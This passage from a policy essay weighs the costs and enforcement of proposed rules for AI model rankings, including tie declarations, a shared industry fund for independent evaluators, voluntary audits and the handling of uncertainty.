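Following the rules would make rankings more expensive. If Gemini and Astra differed on a fifth of the tasks, Artificial Analysis would need about 5,000 tasks, instead of 161, to show that such a small lead was real. But an evaluator can declare a tie at no extra expense, and stating the date, purpose and funding sources takes little effort.

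Private questions and equal preparation cost much more. Wohnig and colleagues admit that their system would take more work at the start. The AI Security Institute says it is still an open question how much effort to spend on getting the best from each model when time is short. If only rich evaluators could afford to follow the rules, industry money might influence rankings even more.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An evaluator would then depend less on any one developer. Together, the companies could still influence evaluators, so somebody else should decide who gets the money. An evaluator that can't afford to follow the expensive rules can publish its scores without a ranking, which makes unequal preparation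 less harmful.

The rules are also mostly voluntary. The group behind the Berlin Principles later began auditing university rankings and awarding a label to those that pass. The AI Evaluator Forum could do the same, since AEF-1 already includes a checklist.

A more serious objection is that readers may ignore the caveats. The disclaimer in CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, for example, didn't restrain the commerce secretary. People will still quote a numbered list even if a note about margins of error is printed below it.

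An evaluator has good reason to show the uncertainty in the result itself. If it lists three models as joint first, a journalist can't name a single winner without contradicting the source. The evaluator can't stop a politician or a company from claiming victory anyway, but it can publicly correct the claim, and it should, even when the publicity is good for its business.
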